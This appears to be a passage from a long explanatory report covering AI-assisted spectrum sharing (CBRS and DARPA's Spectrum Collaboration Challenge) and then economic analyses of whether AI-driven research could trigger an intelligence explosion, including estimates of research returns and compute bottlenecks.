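A better detector reduces both kinds of error. In this model, listening for four times as long could cut both error rates to about 0.004%. But the radio can't use the channel while it listens, and the licence holder may start transmitting just after it stops listening. Machine learning can help by recognising the shape of a radar pulse in less time, or by predicting when the next one will come.

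### Databases and CBRS

Existing sharing systems mostly rely on databases. *Use It or Share It* traces automated coordination in the US to the unused gaps between television channels, known as TV white space. The best-known later system is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) in the 3.5 gigahertz band, part of a range that US military radars use heavily. According to *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026), CBRS has three tiers: incumbents such as the Navy come first, companies with priority licences come second, and anyone else with approved equipment can use what is left. The first commercial networks were due in mid-September 2019, according to Nextgov's *Twin shared-spectrum efforts close in on milestones* (2019).

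A CBRS base station reports its location to a central database and requests a channel. The database calculates how far the signal would travel, checks whether it would interfere with higher-priority users, and grants or refuses permission. When sensors along the coast detect naval radar, the database moves other users off the radar's frequencies. This process uses very little AI because the database applies fixed priorities and a formula for how signals weaken with distance. Only the radar sensors would benefit much from machine learning.

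A database can protect a receiver that never transmits, such as a satellite ground station, because it stores the receiver's location. *Scarcity to Abundance* notes that a regulator can let private companies run the databases while keeping final authority, and can change the priorities later without making anyone's equipment obsolete.

The main drawback of CBRS is that it is slow. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020) puts the time scale of CBRS at a day and its channels at a fixed 10 megahertz. In learned sharing, radios would sense, predict and negotiate spectrum use within seconds, in channels of any width and without a central database. This approach needs far more AI, and its largest public test ended in 2019.

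### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge in 2016 to test whether radios could manage spectrum better than people who assign it in advance. Thirty teams from five countries signed up, and DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes, according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019).

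The teams competed in the Colosseum, a room of servers and radios at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. It had 128 radio nodes, each with a processor, a GPU and a software-defined radio, whose signals engineers can change by reprogramming it. The radios were connected to an emulator instead of antennas, and the emulator calculated how each signal would fade, bounce and arrive late in a particular place. Each radio had two channels, making 256 in total, so the emulator handled 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible paths. The Colosseum also sent the radios realistic traffic, such as video and email, and recorded what got through.

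A match put three to five teams' networks in the same band. Some matches added jammers or incumbents (older systems, such as radars, that the teams had to protect). One node in each network had a wired link to the other teams. The networks used this link to report which frequencies they planned to use and when, where their radios were, and how well they were doing.

Teams scored points by delivering traffic on time and at the required data rate, but a team's match score also depended on the weakest network in the match. A team benefited fully from its own traffic only once every network had passed a threshold, so it couldn't win by taking all the spectrum.

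DARPA held three main events:

- **December 2017:** 19 teams played 475 matches with up to 15 radios in each. Ten teams won $750,000 each.
- **December 2018:** 15 teams took part, with up to 50 radios in a match. The eight best then had to beat fixed allocation.
- **October 2019:** Ten finalists met in Los Angeles. Their scenarios included a wildfire, a shopping mall and a band that shrank from 20 megahertz to 10 and then 5.

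GatorWings, a University of Florida team, beat MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers, by one point to win the $2 million first prize, according to DARPA (2019).

### What the winning radios did

GatorWings divided the band into 40 channels and 10 time slots, giving 400 "pockets". With up to 100 streams of traffic to place, there were 100^400 possible schedules, or 10^800. Shea, who co-led the team, says no single machine-learning model could solve the whole problem. The team split it into three steps. The software chose which channels to use, then which streams to accept, and finally which stream went in each pocket. It used conventional optimisation for most of the last two steps.

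GatorWings' win is good evidence for automatic spectrum sharing but poor evidence for machine learning. DARPA credited the team with using reinforcement learning in its announcement. But according to Shea, the team had built both a learned system and an expert system (a set of rules written by people) for choosing channels, and switched to the expert system in the last few weeks because rival teams were changing their strategies too quickly for the learned system to keep up.

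Shea also blames a shortage of training data. A competitor's paper, *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), used records of millions of individual transmissions, easily enough to predict whether the next one will fail. But a whole match gives only one result for a strategy, and the Colosseum could run only a limited number of matches.

The finalist SCATTER, a Belgian and American team, relied more on learning. Giannoulis and colleagues describe a neural network that learned how others were using the band and predicted which slots would be free. A second network sorted signals into radar, jammers, SCATTER's own radios, other teams' radios and noise. The software combined these predictions with the other teams' announcements to give each slot a "goodness" score from 0 to 1. Ordinary rules handled much of the rest, including choosing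 which traffic to send. SCATTER finished sixth, but this is weak evidence of how well its predictions worked, because the teams' radios differed in many other ways.

The radios cooperated because DARPA's scoring rewarded it, and they would have behaved differently under a different reward. MarmotE's members told Vanderbilt University (*Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale*, 2019) that the team always helped the network with the lowest reported score, then went to full power once the others had passed the threshold. SCATTER aimed for a score slightly above the second-weakest team's until every team had passed. According to Shea, a team above the threshold did not have to report its true score.

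### Comparison with fixed allocation

The fairest comparison came in December 2018. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) reports that each team first played alongside four others, using its own fixed 5 megahertz. DARPA then removed the boundaries. To pass, a team had to beat its earlier result and make sure the other four networks beat theirs. Six of the eight teams passed, and DARPA (2018) called this the first time autonomous collaboration had outperformed the usual way of managing spectrum. Four more teams passed soon afterwards and received half-prizes, according to DARPA (2019).

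Each team had five attempts, and repeated attempts make a radio look more reliable than it is, just as they do with a circuit-writing agent. If one success was enough, a team with a 25% chance on each independent attempt would still pass about 76% of the time. The test showed that sharing could beat fixed allocation for everyone at once, but not that it would do so reliably.

At the 2019 final, the programme's manager, Paul Tilghman, gave a much bigger figure, saying the teams had fitted 3.5 times more wireless signals into the band than static or coarse sharing could, as reported in RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. A count of signals doesn't measure spectral efficiency, since some signals carry far more data than others. *Spectrum Intelligent Radio* (2020) mentions an earlier demonstration in which learning radios beat human spectrum managers by 50%, but doesn't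 specify the measure.

RCR Wireless also reports that the radios performed as well as or better than LTE, the 4G standard. Better radio design may partly explain this. A MarmotE member pointed to the team's modem design when comparing it with LTE in the wildfire scenario. In that scenario, MarmotE maintained a difficult aircraft link that other teams didn't attempt.

The Colosseum had no way to switch off the wired announcements, so nobody could measure how much they helped. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, in *SC2 CIL*, built a simpler test with real radios. Once a second, each of up to 40 pairs of radios chose one of 32 channels at random. With announcements, a pair that saw N others planning to use its channel transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise stayed silent.

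Announcements raised total throughput by 4% to 12%, with the largest gain when the band was most crowded. These figures are probably percentage points of the theoretical maximum. With 40 pairs and no announcements, the chance that a pair has its channel to itself is (31/32)^39, or 29%. The back-off rule raises the expected success rate to about 43%. That 14-point increase is close to the measured gain and means that nearly 50% more data gets through. The radios used only advance notice and a simple rule, with no need for AI. A better rule would have moved some pairs to empty channels.

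### After the challenge

The Colosseum moved to Northeastern University, where other researchers can use it. In *AI-Enabled Radios for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, Moerman and Seskar, who worked on SCATTER, write that prize winners also had to test their methods outdoors at POWDER, a radio test site in Salt Lake City. The plan was for the teams' decision software to manage standard 5G radios. Moerman and Seskar concluded that sharing spectrum works better than isolating users, but called the result "just the start".

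In 2022 the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for longer field trials in "radio dynamic zones", areas where software controls the radio energy that enters, leaves or stays inside (Torlak, 2022). Researchers can try automatic sharing in a zone without putting a whole region's users at risk.

These plans have not yet produced a measured gain in everyday use. The gains DARPA reported came from an emulator, where every radio belonged to the experiment and the wired announcements always arrived. CBRS has been in commercial use for years but uses little machine learning.

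Regulators have been more willing to consider AI for measuring spectrum use than for assigning spectrum. In 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into how it could learn more about how commercial bands are actually used, and asked whether machine learning could help. A model could search sensor data for idle bands or for transmitters that break the rules. A person can check its findings before anyone changes a licence, so its mistakes need not cause interference.

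### Hidden transmitters

A sensor can wrongly report a channel as free if a hill or building blocks the signal. Suppose a licence holder transmits to a receiver near a borrower's radio, but a hill stands between the licence holder and the borrower. The borrower detects nothing, transmits, and drowns out the signal at the receiver. Better prediction cannot recover the signal, because it never reached the sensor.

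SCATTER reduced a related problem within its own network by having the transmitter propose several slots and the receiver pick the one that looked best from its position. That protects the borrower's own link, but not the licence holder's receiver. In DARPA's challenge, protected receivers reported how much interference they were getting. Most real receivers don't, so outside the emulator a borrower would need a database or extra sensors.

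If any one sensor can block the channel, adding sensors reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. When three independent sensors each miss 10% of signals and have a 5% false alarm rate, all three miss the same signal only 0.1% of the time, but at least one gives a false alarm 14% of the time. Sensors behind the same hill aren't independent, so adding more there would help very little.

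### Radios that learn against each other

A radio that learns by trial and error normally assumes that the same action will keep having similar results. This assumption fails when nearby radios are learning too. Suppose two radios collide on channel 1 and both detect that channel 2 was empty. Both move to channel 2, collide again, and return to channel 1. If each instead moves with a probability of one half, they end up on separate channels after two tries on average, but a third radio or a change in traffic can disrupt this arrangement.

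Researchers have tried several kinds of reinforcement learning on this problem. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* cites work on deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action, and comparisons with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. Either method can learn to respond well to the neighbours it trained with. GatorWings' experience suggests that responding to new neighbours is harder, and in a real city every software update would create new ones.

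Some failures are unrelated to strategy. In a match at DARPA's earlier spectrum challenge, one team began by drawing its logo in radio signals, which somehow stopped its opponent from starting to transmit. Neither team expected this, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Radio Wrestlers Fight It Out at the DARPA Spectrum Challenge*.

### Proving that a radio won't interfere

A licence holder will want evidence that a learning radio rarely causes interference before letting it into its band. If the radio makes n independent test transmissions without causing interference, engineers can be 95% confident that its true interference rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million transmissions without interference. A radio that transmits 100 times a second can make that many in a little over eight hours, but transmissions from the same place on the same day aren't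 independent. The test has to cover different terrain, weather, traffic and neighbours.

If a radio keeps learning after the test, its behaviour can change, so the test result may no longer apply. SCATTER's designers eventually let their network adapt during a match but discarded the changes afterwards. A regulator could require similar resets, or set fixed limits on the power and frequency the model can choose. Such limits are easier to certify, but they also rule out some ways of sharing spectrum that learning might find.

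Radios that each cause little interference can still cause harm together. If a radar can tolerate 1 unit of interference and ten radios each add 0.15, the total is 1.5. Shea's slides include a match in which GatorWings tried to protect a vehicle's radar but failed because of another team. In CBRS, the database records which radios had permission to transmit. Without such a record, an investigator would have to work out which radio caused the trouble, and then whether its owner, its manufacturer or the company that trained its model should pay. Shea lists monitoring, enforcement and certification among the unsolved problems.

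### Who gets priority

Even perfect predictions of when a channel will be idle would not settle who may use it. Mobile operators have paid billions for exclusive licences, and some would see compulsory sharing as taking back part of what they bought. Supporters of a "use it or share it" policy reply that licence holders lose nothing if others use only idle spectrum and leave on request, and that sharing discourages hoarding. A fire service could reasonably object that it holds its idle channel in reserve and needs it free the moment a fire starts.

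People also have to decide what the radios should maximise. Suppose one schedule delivers 100 megabits per second in total but gives the weakest network only 2, while another delivers 90 and gives it 10. A model can find both schedules, but the choice between them depends on how much the weakest network's users matter. DARPA chose a scoring rule that protected them, but an operator that had paid for the band might choose the schedule with the higher total.

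## What faster design means for the pace of AI progress

Better code, chips and radio links speed up AI development only if they help someone build the next AI system sooner or at lower cost. That system might then improve the code and chips further, and the cycle could repeat. Whether the cycle speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how soon it reaches the people or machines doing the research.

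### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three such feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other ways to get more from the same chips | About three months to train a new leading model, less to fine-tune an old one |
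| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the processes that make them | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can use records of their own researchers' work as training data. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists often pass their knowledge on in person, and most of them don't work for AI companies. Building factories also takes physical work, and robots have improved more slowly than software.

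Accelerator programs belong to the software loop because they get more out of existing chips. AlphaEvolve has already closed this loop once, when Gemini models found a change that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A company can install a faster program within days. The gain is limited, though, because a program that already reaches 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Better training methods have no such obvious limit.

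Most of the code that agents write at AI companies also belongs to the software loop. A Wi-Fi driver for an old laptop doesn't belong to it, but the low-level software that got the Jalapeño accelerator running contributes to it, because a new accelerator is useless without such software.

Circuit design, verification and layout belong to the chip technology loop, along with manufacturing research at companies such as TSMC and ASML. OpenAI planned to start using the Jalapeño chip in its data centres about a year after tape-out, so an improvement to a circuit takes far longer to help AI researchers than a faster program does. Design tools do little for the chip production loop because they don't build factories.

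Better radio links mostly help deliver AI to its users, since the accelerators that train a model exchange data over cables. Text needs very little radio capacity. A 500-token reply takes up about 2 kilobytes, which a phone near the edge of a 5G cell, with a link of 22.5 megabits per second, can download in under a millisecond. The model may need several seconds to generate it. Video from a robot or a pair of smart glasses needs much more capacity, so better links could indirectly support AI development by bringing AI companies new customers and more money for chips.

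### When a loop accelerates

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion might not happen, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies of the system. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

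The general condition depends on a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Let S be software quality and R the total research. Then, for some constant k,

S = k × R^r

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to S, then research also goes twice as fast after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

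2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is exactly 1, this equals 1 and every doubling takes equally long. When r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, and when r is 0.7, about 35% more. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fifth | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 54 days | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 150 days |
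| 1.2 | 27 days | 24 days | 19 days | 121 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 5 days | 73 days |

Even with r at 0.7, software would double five times, becoming 32 times as good, in less than ten months. Eth and Davidson compare that pace to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. So a loop that fades could still bring a year of very fast change if the first doubling is fast.

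With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about nine months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. At some point r has to fall below 1, but the formula doesn't show when.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but they advise readers to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

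More careful estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, which explains its approach in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and from Ho and Whitfill's later *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted such figures for new capabilities and limited computing power.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
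|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | | Epoch AI |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | | Epoch AI |
| Three fields of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
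| AI software with a fixed set of chips | | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it. The data therefore suggest acceleration but don't rule out deceleration.

The data are also weak in ways that the ranges don't capture. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list several problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out unpublished work and doesn't account for how good each researcher was. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed set of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would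 raise r.

Another problem is that the AI estimates mostly measure the cost of training a model. The formula uses the number of AI researchers a company can run, which depends on the cost of running a model.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate that progress might become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else limited it. Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6. That seems high, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the rate, and r stayed at about 1.4, the same acceleration would take nearly two years.

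Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would advance the debate more than further analysis of old data. For example, an AI company could give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra researchers, which would be cheaper.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The formula for r describes a time when AI does all the research. People still do some of it, so today's loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by multiplying three quantities:

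(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from software)

Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the return to research, multiplied by the capability gained from software and by the research productivity gained per point of capability, is greater than 1. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of training methods both roughly tripled each year. The capability gained from software is estimated at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make research more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

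Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that many developers used in METR's first trial, when AI brought no clear speed-up. Assuming a factor of 1 at that time, the published estimates of the speed-up since then give these gains per point:

| Estimated speed-up | How researchers got it | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4–2 times | METR asked technical workers about their own productivity | 2–4% |
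| About 2 times | METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after late 2025 | 4% |
| About 4 times | Anthropic asked its own staff | 9% |

Cunningham and colleagues use the highest figure, a factor of four, which gives an increase of 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09), still short of 15%. They think a factor of four is very likely too high. A speed-up in people's own work also overstates the effect on research as a whole, which needs computing power too. By this calculation, AI is helping AI research a great deal, but the loop can't yet accelerate on its own.

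However, the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, AI would have added 19% per point (4^(1/8) = 1.19), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff and found that Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

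Forecasts of what full automation would add are much less certain. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates that software research would at first go 2 to 20 times as fast, and calls them very speculative. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes from simulations that AI progress over a whole year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts are divided and the evidence is mixed. In a study it cites, forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, even if AI could beat human researchers on projects lasting a month.

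### Experiments need computing power

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate work, are among the best-known sceptics. According to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but still expect AI to make the economy double every year or two. Erdil's main reason is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Erdil says that automating research is useful, but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) attributes a similar view to Erdil and a colleague, Matthew Barnett.

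Epoch AI made the objection more precise with a standard economic formula. Let L be the amount of AI research labour, K the computing power for experiments, and Y the pace of progress, all set to 1 today:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour (L) can replace computing power (K). The elasticity of substitution equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, the term with L shrinks towards zero as L grows. Progress therefore can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's pace, however many researchers a company adds.

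| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American factories that estimated an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast, and that progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

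Davidson has called limited computing power the strongest objection, and answers it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The factory data cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers can often test an idea on a small model and predict how a large one will behave, whereas a washing machine factory can't replace its production line with a small model.

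Davidson's best argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Davidson also points out that the largest models have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible experiments near that size has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments near that size really matter.

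This shows that not every experiment has to be near the largest size. But the total supply of computing power grew throughout that decade, so it doesn't show that researchers could manage without more. AI companies act as if experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training of its products.

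*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of how easily research labour can replace computing power, and the result depends on the model used. In the basic model, labour can easily replace computing power. In a second model, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the elasticity of substitution between the two falls to about zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing unless computing power grows too. The data can't show which model is right.

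Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Limited computing power would then hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration, but it could stop the later ones. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could, in less than a year, match the effect of training with 100,000 times the computing power.

If the sceptics are right about experiments, faster accelerator programs and better chips become more valuable because they provide more of the scarce computing power. When programs take 7% less time to run, a company's chips can do 7.5% more work, so its researchers can run 7.5% more experiments. This doesn't fully remove the bottleneck, because the company may instead use the savings to train a larger model, which may then need larger experiments.

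### Ideas, training runs and missing data

The value of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a lower r means each doubling takes more research. It is unclear how long r will stay above 1. Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room for improvement, because training an AI system takes far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits. That number depends on rough comparisons with the brain, so it is much weaker evidence than the estimates of r.

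Progress could stall much earlier if AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The method then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as much computing power as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to the same step raises that only to about 2. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that stalls in this way a "growth spurt". Growth spurts are most likely where tests are quick and reliable, as they are for accelerator programs.

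The same arithmetic applies to research tasks that only people can do. If these make up 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But the share may shrink as AI models improve, and each time it halves, the limit doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is another obstacle.

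Training also takes time. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year, however fast the research goes. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each improvement to shorten its training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. Researchers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Both methods work today on a small scale, but nobody knows how far they can go.

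Data could be a harder limit outside software. Erdil and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan both argue that AI can't work out many details of the real world by reasoning and has to observe them. Davidson accepts this for many subjects but not for AI research, where a company can produce the data by running experiments on its own computers. Chip design falls in between, because a simulator can produce endless data about circuits but only a factory can show how a new manufacturing process behaves.

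### Factories set the pace for chips

The chip technology loop has higher returns than the software loop but much longer delays. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of all the effort and equipment put into chip research. They attribute 60% of that to human thinking, which gives an r of 3. They double this to 6 because faster chips let a company both run more AI researchers and train better ones. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. These adjustments are rough, but even a large error would leave r above 1.

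Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%, if regulation and other human decisions don't slow them down. The loops also reinforce each other, and in their model the values of r add up. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, each loop would fade on its own, but their combined r would be 1.2 and they would accelerate together. Faster chip design could therefore matter even if the sceptics are right about software.

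A new chip would still take time, because even an instant design has to be manufactured. Suppose a company releases a new accelerator every 24 months and each is twice as good as the last, so its chips improve by 41% a year. If AI cuts the cycle to 16.4 months, as in the earlier example with faster RTL and verification, they improve by 66% a year. But part of each doubling normally comes from better manufacturing and memory, which arrive on their suppliers' schedules, so the real gain would be smaller. Many companies also have several teams working on overlapping generations, so they already release chips more often than one project's length would allow.

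Forethought also cites a report on chip design whose interviewees guessed that an AI designer thinking 100 times as fast as a person could raise computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 in a year, making hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast. A perfect GPU design might be 10 to 100 times better than current ones. The measured gains so far are far smaller. The best of AMD's blocks improved by 14%, and the savings OpenAI reported for Jalapeño's arithmetic units would shrink a typical accelerator by only a few per cent. But those projects refined parts of an existing design, while the guesses are about redesigning the whole chip. Frostbite's agents did attempt a whole-chip redesign, and their gain was within the guessed range, but only in simulation and against a fairly simple rival.

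### Testing and institutions

When AI speeds up only part of a job, unfinished work can pile up at the next stage. Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but doesn't speed up testing, the backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two.

A longer list of hypotheses may help scientists choose better ones to test, but it doesn't make the tests faster. Similarly, writing software and designing circuits faster left more work for reviewers and verification teams. AI research has an advantage over most sciences because many of its tests run on computers. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, even if AI wrote the hypothesis.

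Society may also be slow to use better AI. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. A hospital that gets a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Their position is largely compatible with Davidson's. Davidson asks how fast AI could improve inside a company, and they ask how fast the rest of the world will change as a result. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both in one model, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader, economically useful abilities grow more slowly. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

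The gap between those narrow and broad abilities may not last. An AI system that got very good at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn open-ended tasks from far fewer examples, which would quickly make its narrow progress broad. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply to the hospital, but much less to an AI company that can install a new model the day it is ready.

Institutions can slow the AI companies too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If experiments need as much computing power as Erdil expects, a planning dispute over a data centre could delay AI research more than faster chip design speeds it up.
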